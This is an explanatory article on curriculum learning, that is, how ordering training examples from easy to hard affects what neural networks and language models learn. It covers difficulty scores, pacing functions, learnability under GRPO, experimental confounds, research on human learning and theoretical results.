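# Curriculum learning: when the order of easy and hard training examples changes what a model learns

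## What a training curriculum is and how one is built

Curriculum learning is a family of methods for training machine-learning models in which the difficulty of the examples changes over time, from easy to hard unless stated otherwise. The plan for this change is called a curriculum, and the reverse plan, with hard examples first, is called an anti-curriculum. The idea comes from schooling. It is hard to test whether the order of examples changes what a model can do afterwards, especially on harder problems, when the examples and the amount of computation stay the same. The question matters where people can reliably check only easy problems, because a model's skill at hard problems must then come largely from what it learned on easy ones. Unlike training on easy problems alone, a curriculum still needs correct answers for the hard problems at the end, but if order matters, a model might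 learn more from a small number of checked hard examples.

### How training works, and where order enters

A neural network is a large function whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is on an example. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which small changes to the parameters would raise the loss fastest, so the training program moves the parameters a little the opposite way. It does this for one small batch of examples at a time. With parameters θ, batch loss L and learning rate η, one update is

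θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Most runs lower it as training proceeds, which is called learning rate decay. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) lowered it along a cosine curve that reached zero at the last step. Decay makes the order of examples matter even without a curriculum, because an example seen near the end moves the parameters less than it would have earlier.

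Order would matter even at a constant learning rate. The gradient depends on the current parameters, so an update on batch A changes the gradient that batch B then produces, and training on A then B generally gives different parameters from training on B then A. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) reports an extreme case in arithmetic modulo 9,973, with 0.3% of the possible inputs as training data. Two runs that each repeated its own fixed sequence on every pass reached 99.5% test accuracy within 487 and 659 passes. A run that reshuffled the same examples before each pass had 0.30% accuracy after 5,000 passes. The result shows that order can decide the outcome, though only on one toy task. It isn't evidence for putting easy examples before hard ones, because one of the two successful sequences was itself a random shuffle.

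One full pass over the data is an epoch. Image classifiers typically train for many epochs (100 in the standard runs of Wu and colleagues), so the effect of an early ordering has time to fade. Large language models usually make a single pass over their text. Elgaar and Amiri (2026) point out in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* that each sample then appears exactly once, so the order determines which stage of training it can influence.

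Language models are trained in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and reasoning, partly by having it imitate good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own attempts and is updated to make well-rewarded ones more probable. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a final number with the known answer. If an untrained model almost never earns the reward, the reward is sparse and the model has little to learn from.

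### Score, pace and direction

*A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020) reduces the design of a curriculum to two components, a "Difficulty Measurer" and a "Training Scheduler". Wu and colleagues use three ingredients, which makes experiments easier to compare:

- a difficulty score, the number that ranks examples from easy to hard;
- a pacing function g(t), which gives the number of ranked examples in use at step t;
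- a direction: easy first, hard first, or random.

The basic algorithm, which Hacohen and Weinshall (2019), in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, set out in pseudo-code, is short:

1. Score all N examples and sort them.
2. At step t, take the first g(t) examples as the current pool.
3. Draw a batch uniformly at random from the pool and make one update.
4. Repeat, with g(t) rising towards N.

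Ordinary training, or uniform sampling, is the special case where g(t) equals N from the start. Hacohen and Weinshall also keep the classes balanced inside the pool, because otherwise the easiest tenth of an image collection might be mostly ships. Their simplest pacing function jumps once, from a fixed fraction of the easiest examples to the full dataset. Another multiplies the pool's size by a constant factor at regular intervals.

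Suppose ten examples are ranked from 1 (easiest) to 10 (hardest), and a model trains for 600 updates that each use one example. The pool of available examples grows by two every 120 updates.

| Updates | Curriculum | Anti-curriculum | Random-order control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–120 | 1, 2 | 10, 9 | 7, 2 |
| 121–240 | 1 to 4 | 10 to 7 | 7, 2, 10, 5 |
| 241–360 | 1 to 6 | 10 to 5 | the same four, plus 1, 9 |
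| 361–480 | 1 to 8 | 10 to 3 | the same six, plus 4, 3 |
| 481–600 | all ten | all ten | all ten |

Under the curriculum, example 1, the easiest, comes up about 60 + 30 + 20 + 15 + 12 = 137 times, and example 10, the hardest, comes up about 12 times. Uniform sampling would draw each of them about 60 times. So the curriculum changes how often examples appear as well as their order, and the easiest appears about eleven times as often as the hardest.

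### Four kinds of difficulty score

Some difficulty scores measure the structure of the problem. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a large mathematics model to count the reasoning steps in each maths problem and grade its notation from 1 (basic arithmetic) to 5 (integrals, limits, set theory).

Surface features of text are practical measures of difficulty for large pretraining corpora because they take little compute. Elgaar and Amiri sorted text by the age at which people typically learn its words, by word frequency and by the variety of its verbs. All three correlate with the loss of trained models on the same samples (0.62, 0.73 and 0.76 respectively), so they track something like difficulty. But they also track other things. Sorting by frequency put much of the programming material early, medical abstracts near the middle and general web text late,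 and the highest-scoring samples included keyword lists and other junk.

A third option is the loss or confidence of a reference model. Hacohen and Weinshall took scores from a classifier built on a network pretrained on a larger image collection, or else trained the same network once without a curriculum and ranked the images by its confidence. The reference model has to be good enough. In *Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework*, Kommalage, Mohottala and colleagues (2026) used a teacher's scores to split test images into five difficulty bins. When the teacher had been trained on all the data, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 64% on the easiest bin to under 30% on the hardest. When the teacher had been trained on a tenth of the data, the accuracies on all five bins were within three points of each other. A reference model can also train for too long. Wu and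 colleagues found that several scores agreed closely, except for the loss of one network after 180 epochs, by which time it had probably memorised the training images.

These scores can all be fixed before training begins. The success rate of the current model, the remaining kind, moves during training.

### Success rate and learnability

The success rate p is the fraction of attempts at a problem that the current model gets right. With K attempts, the estimate is the number of successes divided by K. Learnability is p(1 − p):

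| Success rate p | Learnability p(1 − p) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 |

*No Regrets* (2024) explains the product p(1 − p) intuitively: p is the chance of a positive learning experience, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. The product is also the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome, which is why it matters in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same problem. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and four are correct. The average reward is 0.5, so each correct answer is 0.5 above the average and each wrong one 0.5 below, and the update pushes the model towards the correct answers. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to the update. A group of eight contains both correct and wrong answers 99%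 of the time at p = 0.5, about 57% of the time at p = 0.1, and about 8% of the time at p = 0.01.

Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) prove in *LILO*, under some assumptions, that the improvement from one gradient step has an upper bound proportional to learnability. Because this is only an upper bound, a problem with high learnability may still produce little improvement. The proportionality also doesn't hold for GRPO in its usual form, which divides by the spread of the group's rewards. This division removes the bound's dependence on learnability except at p = 0 and p = 1, where there is still no signal.

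Measurements of p are noisy. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 0.1, it has a 43% chance of failing all of eight attempts, which makes the problem look impossible. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) labelled maths problems as hard if a small language model succeeded in at most 10% of its attempts. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, repeated labellings had an agreement score of only 0.63 to 0.73, where 1 means identical sets of hard problems. The paper projects that a score of 0.90 would take 242 attempts per problem. The true success rate also changes during training. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, followed 1,495 school maths problems through one GRPO run and found that individual problems became easier and then harder again, even while the overall ranking stayed fairly stable.

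Even under uniform sampling, models learn easy examples before hard ones. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning on a mixture of multiplication problems learned the ones with fewer digits first, which helped them learn the longer ones. A curriculum therefore has to improve on a baseline in which models already learn easy examples first.

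### What a curriculum could gain

A curriculum may speed up training, so that the model reaches a given accuracy after fewer updates, though an ordinary run would catch up if it continued for longer. It may also produce a better final model, in which case the gap remains after both runs have stopped improving. An experimenter who stops both runs early cannot tell these two gains apart.

The most interesting gain from a curriculum would be learning a task that the model could not otherwise learn. This is clearest when rewards are sparse. If a model solves a hard task once in 10,000 attempts, then with eight attempts per problem, only about one problem in 1,250 produces any success to learn from. Training on easier versions might raise that rate enough for the model to start learning from the hard task.

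### What experiments confuse

Order, in the strict sense, is the sequence of examples when each one gets used equally often. Few curriculum experiments change only that.

Most curricula change the amount of data in use as well as its order, because the pool of examples starts small. Hacohen and Weinshall warn that a small pool acts like a higher learning rate early in training, so a fair comparison needs separate tuning for each condition. Without it, an experimenter may credit the curriculum with a gain that came from a better learning rate.

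Selecting examples is different from ordering them. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) distinguishes sorting a fixed dataset, which the model must use in full, from drawing on a practically unlimited pool under a fixed budget. In the second case, the schedule also determines which examples the model never trains on. *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP* (2026), a survey of work on language, finds that many studies described as curriculum learning actually clean or filter data. If the "hard" examples are mislabelled or garbled, leaving them out helps for reasons unrelated to the progression from easy to hard.

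Building a curriculum also takes compute. Ranking images by a network's own confidence requires training that network once beforehand, and measuring success rates requires extra attempts. In one of the set-ups of Foster and colleagues, choosing problems by learnability lengthened each training iteration from 220 to 280 seconds, so the reduction in steps overstates the reduction in time.

The random-order control deals with part of this. It keeps the pacing function but replaces the difficulty ranking with a random one, as in the last column of the ten-example table. The pool size and number of updates then match the curriculum's throughout training, so any remaining difference comes from the ranking.

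Kommalage and colleagues show why the random-order control is worth running. They trained an image network, ResNet-18, on the 50,000 images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, and in the paced runs they added a fifth of the data every 20 epochs. With cosine decay of the learning rate, accuracy was 89.20% for ordinary training, 84.44% for the random-order control, 86.13% for the curriculum and 79.94% for the anti-curriculum. Pacing therefore lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, and ranking by difficulty recovered 1.7 of them. Without the control, easy-first order would have seemed to help by six points when compared with the anti-curriculum, or to do harm when compared with ordinary training. The paced runs probably also used less compute. If an epoch there means one pass over the current pool, they processed 40% fewer images than the ordinary run.

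Even this control does not isolate the effect of order. In the ten-example table, the curriculum repeats examples 1 and 2 most often, while the control repeats 7 and 2, so the comparison mixes the effect of seeing easy examples first with the effect of seeing them more often. A single pass over a fixed, sorted dataset removes the difference in repetition, but with text, the mix of sources then changes during the pass, as it did in the frequency-sorted corpus.

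### Origins of the method

The psychologist Jeffrey Elman argued for "the importance of starting small" in *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993). His network had failed to learn an artificial grammar from the full set of sentences but succeeded when simple sentences came first, and he claimed that starting small could make otherwise unlearnable tasks learnable. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) named the method and proposed the other two benefits, faster training and a better end point, with small experiments on shapes and text. It formally defines a curriculum as a sequence of training mixtures in which variety keeps rising, no example ever loses weight, and the last stage is the full target data. This definition excludes Elman's own schedule, which phased out the simple sentences, but the term is now used more loosely.

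## Studies of human and animal learners, and what machine learning took from them

Psychologists were teaching animals and children in stages long before Elman trained his network. Papers on curriculum learning often cite shaping, the zone of proximal development and scaffolding as precedents, but none of these is quite the same as sorting examples from easy to hard.

### Shaping, the zone of proximal development and scaffolding

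B. F. Skinner illustrates shaping in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953) with a pigeon that has to peck a spot on the wall of its box. Left alone, the bird might never do it. So the experimenter first gives food when the bird turns slightly towards the spot, then only when it moves closer, then only when its head comes near, and finally only for a peck. Shaping changes which behaviour is rewarded, while the box and the spot stay the same. It solves the problem of sparse reward because the bird gets food even for rough attempts.

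The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky defined the zone of proximal development as the gap between what a child can solve alone and with help. In *Mind in Society*, a 1978 English collection of his work, he imagines two children who both test at the level of an eight-year-old. With hints, one can solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds, and the other only those meant for nine-year-olds. Their unaided scores are the same, so the zone cannot be measured from those scores.

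Scaffolding is the help a tutor gives a learner with a task. Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving*, watched a tutor help thirty children aged three to five build a pyramid from 21 interlocking wooden blocks. The tutor let each child do as much as possible alone and stepped in when the child got stuck. The youngest mostly needed coaxing into the task, while the oldest mostly wanted someone to check their work. Every child built the same pyramid, and the tutor gave less help as the child became more competent. The equivalent in machine learning would be to give a model hints or partial solutions and reduce them during training, which differs from ranking problems by difficulty.

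### Easy-to-hard transfer

Experiments on discrimination learning come closer to a curriculum. Wisniewski, Radell and colleagues (2017), in *Benefits of fading in perceptual learning are driven by more than dimensional attention*, describe a 1952 experiment by Lawrence in which rats that began with 30 easy brightness trials later outperformed rats trained only on the hard contrast. But the two groups saw different stimuli, so the easy trials might have helped at any point in training. An earlier birdsong experiment from the same laboratory as the 2017 paper addressed this by adding hard-first and random orders. Listeners who went from easy to hard did best and those who went from hard to easy did worst, although both groups heard easy contrasts.

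Easy examples may help by showing the learner which feature to attend to. Wisniewski and colleagues tested this by having 20 people judge whether sweeping tones were fast or slow. Each person trained on gradually harder contrasts in one pitch range and only on hard contrasts in another. On a final test at the hardest contrast, people did moderately better in the range with gradual training (d = 0.49 standard deviations). They knew that speed was the relevant feature in both ranges, so attention cannot fully explain the advantage. It does seem to matter in some tasks, since Pashler and Mozer found that the easy-first advantage disappeared once they told participants which feature to use.

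Training on hard examples first can also work better. Spiering and Ashby trained people on categories that required combining two visual features, and the hard-first group did better, presumably because easy examples encourage a rule based on one feature. *The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images* (Roads, Xu and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 62 students saw the same 96 skin-lesion images in opposite orders of difficulty, with 384 trials each. Both groups saw the images of medium difficulty in the middle session, and the easy-first group did much better in that session (d = 1.15). The groups did not differ significantly on new images immediately after training. Two weeks later, the easy-first group had forgotten less about easy and medium images, but not about hard ones. The experiment was large enough to detect only a big difference, so a modest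 advantage for either order remains possible.

Easy practice alone can also teach less than hard practice. In *Differences in the Time Course of Learning for Hard Compared to Easy Training*, people who practised a difficult visual discrimination improved on it more than people who practised an easy version. *Use of auditory learning to manage listening problems in children* describes listeners learning less when they could tell the sounds apart almost every time. Yet listeners who tried to tell identical sounds apart still showed robust learning, which is hard to reconcile with any simple rule about optimal difficulty.

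### How people choose examples for others

In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Participants lined up photographs from least to most graspable and then chose which ones to show. In principle two photographs are enough, because the most graspable "no" and the least graspable "yes" mark the boundary, but nobody started at the boundary. Twenty people began with the object they had rated most graspable and six with the least graspable. The robot did not learn from the photographs, so the experiment shows how people teach but doesn't test whether their method works.

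Khan and colleagues do offer a reason why it might. Suppose a learner doesn't know which feature matters and picks at random among all the single-feature rules that fit the examples so far. Features run from 0 to 1, and the true boundary is at ½ on the relevant one. After one positive example at position a and one negative example at position b, the learner's expected error is

R = [(½ − b)² + (a − ½)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)]

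where c is the total distance between the two examples on the irrelevant features. If c = 1, two examples right at the boundary leave an error of 50%, no better than guessing, because only irrelevant features distinguish them. Examples at the two extremes leave 37.5%. If there are no irrelevant features, c = 0, and the ranking flips: the boundary pair leaves almost no error and the extreme pair leaves 25%. In this model clear examples help because they identify the relevant feature, which fits Pashler and Mozer's result.

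Basu and Christensen (2013), in *Teaching Classification Boundaries to Humans*, tested similar choices on people learning to sort drawings of mushrooms into safe and poisonous. In a pilot with 13 people, training on boundary examples gave 53.6% accuracy, against 71.7% for random examples. In the main experiment, gradually increasing the difficulty raised accuracy by 8 points over random examples (16 people, p = 0.08). The gain was 12 points when the program also picked examples from regions where the person was weak. Neither gain can be attributed to order alone, because people in these conditions also saw a marker of each example's difficulty and received a different mix of examples.

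### Interleaving and desirable difficulties

The psychologist Robert Bjork uses the term desirable difficulties for conditions that make practice harder but improve later memory. Two examples are spacing practice over time and interleaving, which mixes problem types so that consecutive problems need different methods. Blocked practice instead keeps all the problems of one type together. *The role of executive function abilities in interleaved vs. blocked learning of science concepts* describes an experiment in which undergraduates learned to compute the volumes of four solids through blocked or interleaved practice. The blocked group was more accurate on the day of practice, but the interleaved group did much better a week later (d = 1.34).

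*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (Rohrer, Dedrick and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea in schools, with 787 seventh-grade students in 54 classes. Both groups practised the same problems over four months, and only the order differed. According to the US education department's record of the project, *An Efficacy Study of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (IES), the interleaved classes scored 61% on an unannounced test a month after a final review, against 38% for the others (d = 0.83).

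The size of this effect is uncertain. *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (Matlen, 2026) reports preliminary results from a larger replication across eight districts, with 813 students so far. The difference was 0.18 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance. A meta-analysis by Brunmair and Richter also found a small positive effect in mathematics, as Nemeth, Werker and colleagues note in a *Corrigendum* (2019).

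Interleaving can be combined with a curriculum, since mixed assignments can still get harder from month to month. But it counts against sorting strictly by difficulty, because problems of similar difficulty are often of the same type, so a strict sort may produce blocked practice. The geometry experiment also shows that success during practice is a poor predictor of what a person will remember.

### The dispute over starting small

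In his 1993 paper, Elman trained a network to predict the next word in artificial sentences, some with nested relative clauses. One version of the training began with simple sentences. Another used the full mixture from the start but limited the network's memory. Elman wiped the memory after every third or fourth word at first, then lengthened the interval in stages. This also worked, and he suggested that children's limited memory might help them learn language in the same way.

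Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language Acquisition in the Absence of Explicit Negative Evidence*, trained similar networks and found that starting small was unnecessary. Networks that received the full language from the beginning learned it well. When they made the language more like English by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs, starting small made learning worse.

Much of the disagreement came from the initial random weights. Elman's were so close to zero that the trace of earlier words almost vanished before it could affect a prediction, which left little gradient from which to learn long-range patterns. Rohde and Plaut used larger initial weights, and training on the full language then succeeded. The language also mattered. When meaning restricts which nouns and verbs can go together, a noun gives clues about verbs on the far side of a relative clause, so complex sentences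 contain useful evidence that simplified training data leaves out. Rohde and Plaut also argued that recurrent networks learn short-range patterns first even without being made to start small. The dispute is an early example of a curriculum that seemed essential because ordinary training was poorly set up.

### Two formulas for the right difficulty

Machine learning also took from psychology the idea that learners progress fastest on tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, derived a specific number for tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. Let Δ be the strength of the true signal, so that a larger Δ means an easier example. The learner perceives Δ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and its precision is β = 1/σ. It makes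 a mistake when the noise outweighs the signal, which happens with probability

error = F(−βΔ)

where F is the cumulative normal distribution. Learning raises β. The rate at which the error falls as β rises is Δφ(βΔ), with φ the bell curve. This is zero when Δ = 0, because there is no signal to learn from, and close to zero when Δ is large, because the learner is already almost always right. Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives βΔ = 1. The best error rate is therefore F(−1), about 15.9%, which means roughly 84% accuracy, rounded to 85% in the name.

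The best signal strength, 1/β, shrinks as the learner improves, so keeping accuracy at 85% requires steadily harder examples, which makes an easy-to-hard curriculum. With this curriculum, precision grows as the square root of time, whereas at a fixed difficulty it grows only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of time.

The rule assumes that examples come one at a time, that learning is gradient descent on the error rate, and that learning reduces the amount of noise without changing the shape of its distribution. For other noise distributions the optimal accuracy differs, at 82% for Laplacian noise and 75% for Cauchy noise. Wilson and colleagues tested the rule only in simulations, not on people. One simulation used a small network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even, and its accuracy was highest when it trained at or near the predicted error rate.

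Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, set out to formalize Vygotsky's zone and reached a different number. In their simplest case, an agent chooses between an action that can reach the goal and one that never does. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the learning rule, REINFORCE, changes the agent only after a success. Let p be the agent's current success rate on a task and p* the best achievable rate. A success happens with probability p, and the resulting update, of size 2η(1 − p/p*), is smaller the more often the agent already chooses the right action. The expected progress is therefore

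2ηp(1 − p/p*)

which is largest at p = p*/2. If the task is fully solvable, p* = 1 and the best success rate is 50%, the same point at which learnability peaks. The two formulas give these relative speeds of learning, each scaled to a maximum of 1:

| Success rate | 85% rule (Gaussian noise) | Proximal curriculum (p* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
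| 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.19 |

The formulas disagree most at a success rate of 50%. With two possible answers, guessing achieves 50% on an example with no signal. In the goal-reaching task, guessing would almost never succeed, so 50% reflects real skill, and both success and failure are still common. A maths problem with an open-ended answer is more like the goal-reaching task than the dots task.

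The proximal curriculum has no helper, although help defines Vygotsky's zone. *ZPD Teaching Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations (2019)* stays closer to the original idea by studying which of several demonstrators an agent should learn from. The derivation of the proximal curriculum also assumes that practice on one task has no effect on any other. The theorem therefore explains why an agent should avoid wasting attempts, but not why easy tasks would prepare it for hard ones.

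The practical version still worked in simulated tasks where transfer was possible. In a grid-world puzzle, its mean reward halfway through training was 0.30, compared with 0.15 for uniform sampling. By the end, the gap had narrowed to 0.71 versus 0.64, so it mainly sped up learning in this puzzle.

### From people to networks

Wilson and colleagues point out that a Bayesian learner with perfect memory would reach the same conclusions from a fixed set of examples in any order. Order effects therefore depend on the learner's limits, which differ between people and networks. A student can get discouraged or forget a lesson within two weeks. Boredom and motivation don't affect a network, but its learning rate may fall to zero by the end of training, and it may need thousands of updates to learn what a person grasps from one instruction.

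Experiments on people can help researchers guess when the order of examples will affect a network. Starting with easy examples might help when the learner has to pick out the relevant feature from many irrelevant ones, and might hurt when a shortcut solves the easy examples but fails on later ones. Researchers can test both predictions directly on networks. They cannot use the human results to predict the size of an effect in a network, or even its direction, because the direction varies between tasks in people too.

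Direct comparisons between people and networks are rare. In *Learning to Learn*, Singh, You and colleagues (2022) taught both of them families of unfamiliar objects, one family after another. Their method for choosing an order keeps similar families far apart, and the orders it chose were closer than random orders to the ones that worked best for people. The evidence is thin, because each of the 60 possible orders had only two to four usable participants. The orders also did not rank the families by difficulty.

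## Theory: how order can change the path and the end point of training

A model's loss is like a landscape in which each point is a setting of the parameters and the height is the loss at that setting. If the loss is convex, the landscape is a single bowl, and order can change only how fast training reaches the bottom, provided the run finishes on the full data with a small enough learning rate. The loss of a neural network usually has many valleys, so early training may also determine which valley the run ends in. Researchers have proved results about both effects, mostly for models far simpler than the ones people use.

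### Continuation methods

A continuation method solves a hard minimisation problem by first solving a smoothed version and then restoring the detail step by step. In the Gaussian version, which *Probabilistic Gaussian Homotopy* (2026) describes, smoothing replaces the value of a function f at each point by an average over nearby points:

F(x) = average of f(x + σz), with z drawn from a standard bell curve

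The method starts with a large width σ, finds the minimum of F, and tracks that minimum as σ shrinks to zero and F turns back into f.

Take f(x) = x²/10 − cos 3x, a wide bowl with a ripple on it. Its lowest point is at x = 0, where f = −1, but the ripple creates 14 other valleys. Gradient descent that starts at x = 4 gets stuck near x = 4.10, where f is about 0.72. Smoothing gives

F(x) = x²/10 + σ²/10 − e^(−9σ²/2) cos 3x

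so the bowl keeps its shape while the ripple shrinks.

| Width σ | Ripple, relative to the original | Valleys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 1 |

At σ = 1 the factor is e^(−4.5), about 0.011, and a run that starts at x = 4 reaches x = 0. It stays there as the ripple returns.

Continuation can also miss the lowest point. *Continuation Path Learning for Homotopy Optimization* (2023) cites a theorem that, under mild conditions, Gaussian smoothing gives exactly one continuous path from the smoothed problem to the original. But the path runs through stationary points, where the slope is zero, and it may not end at the lowest one. Suppose we replace the ripple with one narrow well at x = 3, with depth 2 and width 0.1. The function's lowest value is now about −1.1, inside the well. Smoothing with σ = 1 reduces the well's depth to 0.2, which leaves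 a single valley near x = 0. The method follows that valley to a value of 0 and misses the well.

The ideal starting point would be the convex envelope, the highest convex function that lies nowhere above f, because f's lowest point is also a lowest point of the envelope. But the envelope is usually impractical to compute. Mobahi and Fisher studied how Gaussian smoothing relates to it in a 2015 paper. In the two examples here, smoothing succeeds when the function's broad shape leads to the best valley and fails when that valley is too narrow to affect the broad shape.

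### Why sorting data need not smooth the loss

Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2009 that a curriculum is a kind of continuation method. In their view, the easy examples define a smoother loss whose minimum leads towards a good local minimum of the full loss.

The analogy is loose. Gaussian smoothing averages the same loss over nearby parameters, whereas a curriculum averages the losses of fewer examples at the same parameters. Fewer examples can make the landscape rougher. Suppose a model has one parameter x and two training examples, with losses

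- easy: x²/10 + 1 − cos 3x
- hard: x²/10 + 1 + cos 3x

The best model for both examples together is x = 0, where the first has a loss of 0 and the second a loss of 2. The average of the two losses is x²/10 + 1, which has a single minimum because the ripples cancel. A curriculum that began with the easy example alone would start on a loss curve with 15 local minima.

Measurements on real networks don't settle whether easy images smooth the loss. Weinshall, Cohen and Amir (2018), in *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning*, compared gradients from batches of 100 images with the gradient over the full data. At the start of training, the easiest images gave gradients closer in direction to the full gradient than the hardest images did, but this difference had vanished after 20 epochs. Easy batches therefore made early updates less noisy, which doesn't show that they made the loss smoother.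 In an already trained network, Hacohen and Weinshall found that the average gradient of easy images pointed well away from the full gradient, while that of a random subset matched it closely. Easy images may steer a network towards a different valley in the loss, but the gradient alone doesn't show whether that valley is better.

### Two meanings of "hard" in linear regression

Weinshall, Cohen and Amir proved their main results for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs and the loss is the squared error. They measure an example's difficulty by its loss under the best possible model. They measure progress by how much one update is expected to reduce the squared distance between the current parameters and the best ones.

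A case with one parameter shows how the result works. Let every input equal 1, let the parameter be a distance e from its best value, and let each label lie Ψ above or Ψ below the best model's prediction with equal probability. The expected progress is

4ηe² − 4η²(e² + Ψ²)

where η is the learning rate. Progress falls as the difficulty Ψ rises. With η = 0.1 and e = 2, it is 1.44 for examples with Ψ = 0 and 1.08 for examples with Ψ = 3. Once e has shrunk to 0.2, progress on the hard examples is −0.35, so on average they push the parameter away from its best value. (The paper's abstract gives the direction the wrong way round, but the theorem and its proof are clear.)

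The theorem supports starting with easy examples but gives no reason to move on to hard ones, because the advantage of easy examples in its formula is the same at every distance e. This follows from the proof's assumption that inputs have the same distribution at every level of difficulty. Under that assumption, hard examples differ from easy ones only in having noisier labels, whereas a hard maths problem can have a correct answer and contain something new.

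The second result is that, among examples of equal difficulty, progress rises with the loss under the current model, provided that the learning rate is small and the inputs meet a condition on how they are spread. In the simplest case, Ψ = 0, all of an example's loss comes from what the model has yet to learn, and progress is roughly 4η times the loss. The rule can fail if difficulty varies. At the best parameters, for instance, only examples with noisy labels have any loss, and updates on them can only make the model worse.

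These two results reconcile curricula with hard-example mining, a family of methods that train on whatever the current model gets most wrong. Weinshall and Amir (2018), in *Theory of Curriculum Learning, with Convex Loss Functions*, call loss under the best model global difficulty and loss under the current model local difficulty. They also extend both results to the hinge loss, which is common in classification. The most useful examples have low global and high local difficulty:

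| | Low loss under the current model | High loss under the current model |
|---|---|---|
| **Low loss under the best model** | already learned | most useful |
| **High loss under the best model** | fitted by accident or memorised | often mislabelled or ambiguous |

A curriculum favours examples that have low loss under the best model, while hard-example mining favours examples that have high loss under the current model. The most useful examples meet both conditions. Mining alone also picks up mislabelled examples, while a curriculum alone wastes updates on what the model already does well. Self-paced learning prefers examples with low current loss, so it tends to miss the most useful ones. In practice nobody has the best model, so a curriculum has to estimate each example's loss under it from a reference model.

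### When a curriculum leaves the optimum in place

In a convex problem with a single optimum, a curriculum can only change the speed. Hacohen and Weinshall looked for a condition under which a curriculum would also leave the optimum of a non-convex problem where it was. They replace the loss L of each example by its utility, e^(−L), which is 1 for a perfect fit and near 0 for a bad one. If p is the set of weights that the curriculum currently gives the examples, then for parameters θ

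weighted utility(θ) = average utility(θ) + Cov[utility(θ), p]

where the covariance is a sum over examples. It is large when the model does best on the examples with the most weight. The condition is that the parameters with the highest average utility also have the highest covariance. If it holds, the weighted landscape has the same optimum as the original, and the optimum's lead over every other setting is at least as large as before. In that sense the landscape gets steeper.

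The proof is one line, since adding a term that is largest at the optimum cannot reduce the optimum's lead. What matters is whether the condition holds. Suppose there are two examples, one easy and one hard, and three possible models with these utilities:

| Model | Easy example | Hard example | Average of both | Easy example only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
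| C | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The easy stage favours C, which uses a shortcut that fits the easy example perfectly but fails on the hard one. C's covariance with the weights is 0.45, compared with 0.30 for A, so the condition fails. If A and B were the only candidates, starting with the easy example would help, because it raises A's lead over B from 0.10 to 0.40.

Hacohen and Weinshall show that the condition holds if the weights are proportional to utility under the best model and the variance of utility is about the same for all plausible parameters. Neither assumption is easy to check without the best model. The result also concerns average utility, whereas training normally minimises average loss, and the two can have different optima. It only compares the optimum with other points, so it doesn't rule out extra local optima on the way there.

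### Learning to ignore irrelevant inputs

Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021), in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, solved a model in which hard examples have correct labels. A fixed "teacher" network labels each input as positive or negative by a linear rule that uses only some of the input's components (half of them in most of the analysis). A "student" network has to learn the rule from these labels. The components that the rule ignores are zero in easy examples and vary as much as the relevant ones in hard examples.

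The student's accuracy has an exact formula:

accuracy = ½ + (1/π) arcsin( R / √(T(Q + ΔQ′)) )

Here R measures how well the student's weights line up with the teacher's, T is the squared size of the teacher's weights, Q and Q′ are the squared sizes of the student's relevant and irrelevant weights, and Δ is the variance of the irrelevant inputs. If the relevant weights point in exactly the right direction but the irrelevant ones are just as large (Q′ = Q), accuracy is 100% on easy examples (Δ = 0) and 75% on hard ones (Δ = 1). If Q′ falls to a tenth of Q, accuracy on hard examples rises to 90%. Doing well on hard examples therefore requires small irrelevant weights as well as relevant weights that point in the right direction.

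Saglietti and colleagues first studied online learning, where the student uses each example once. For each order, they separately tuned the learning rate, the initial weights and the weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The student learned faster with the curriculum than with random order, but its final accuracy was only slightly higher. The curriculum may speed up learning because the update rule changes each weight in proportion to its input. While the irrelevant inputs are zero, only weight decay acts on the irrelevant weights, so the student can learn the relevant ones without interference. If no components are irrelevant, the curriculum has no benefit.

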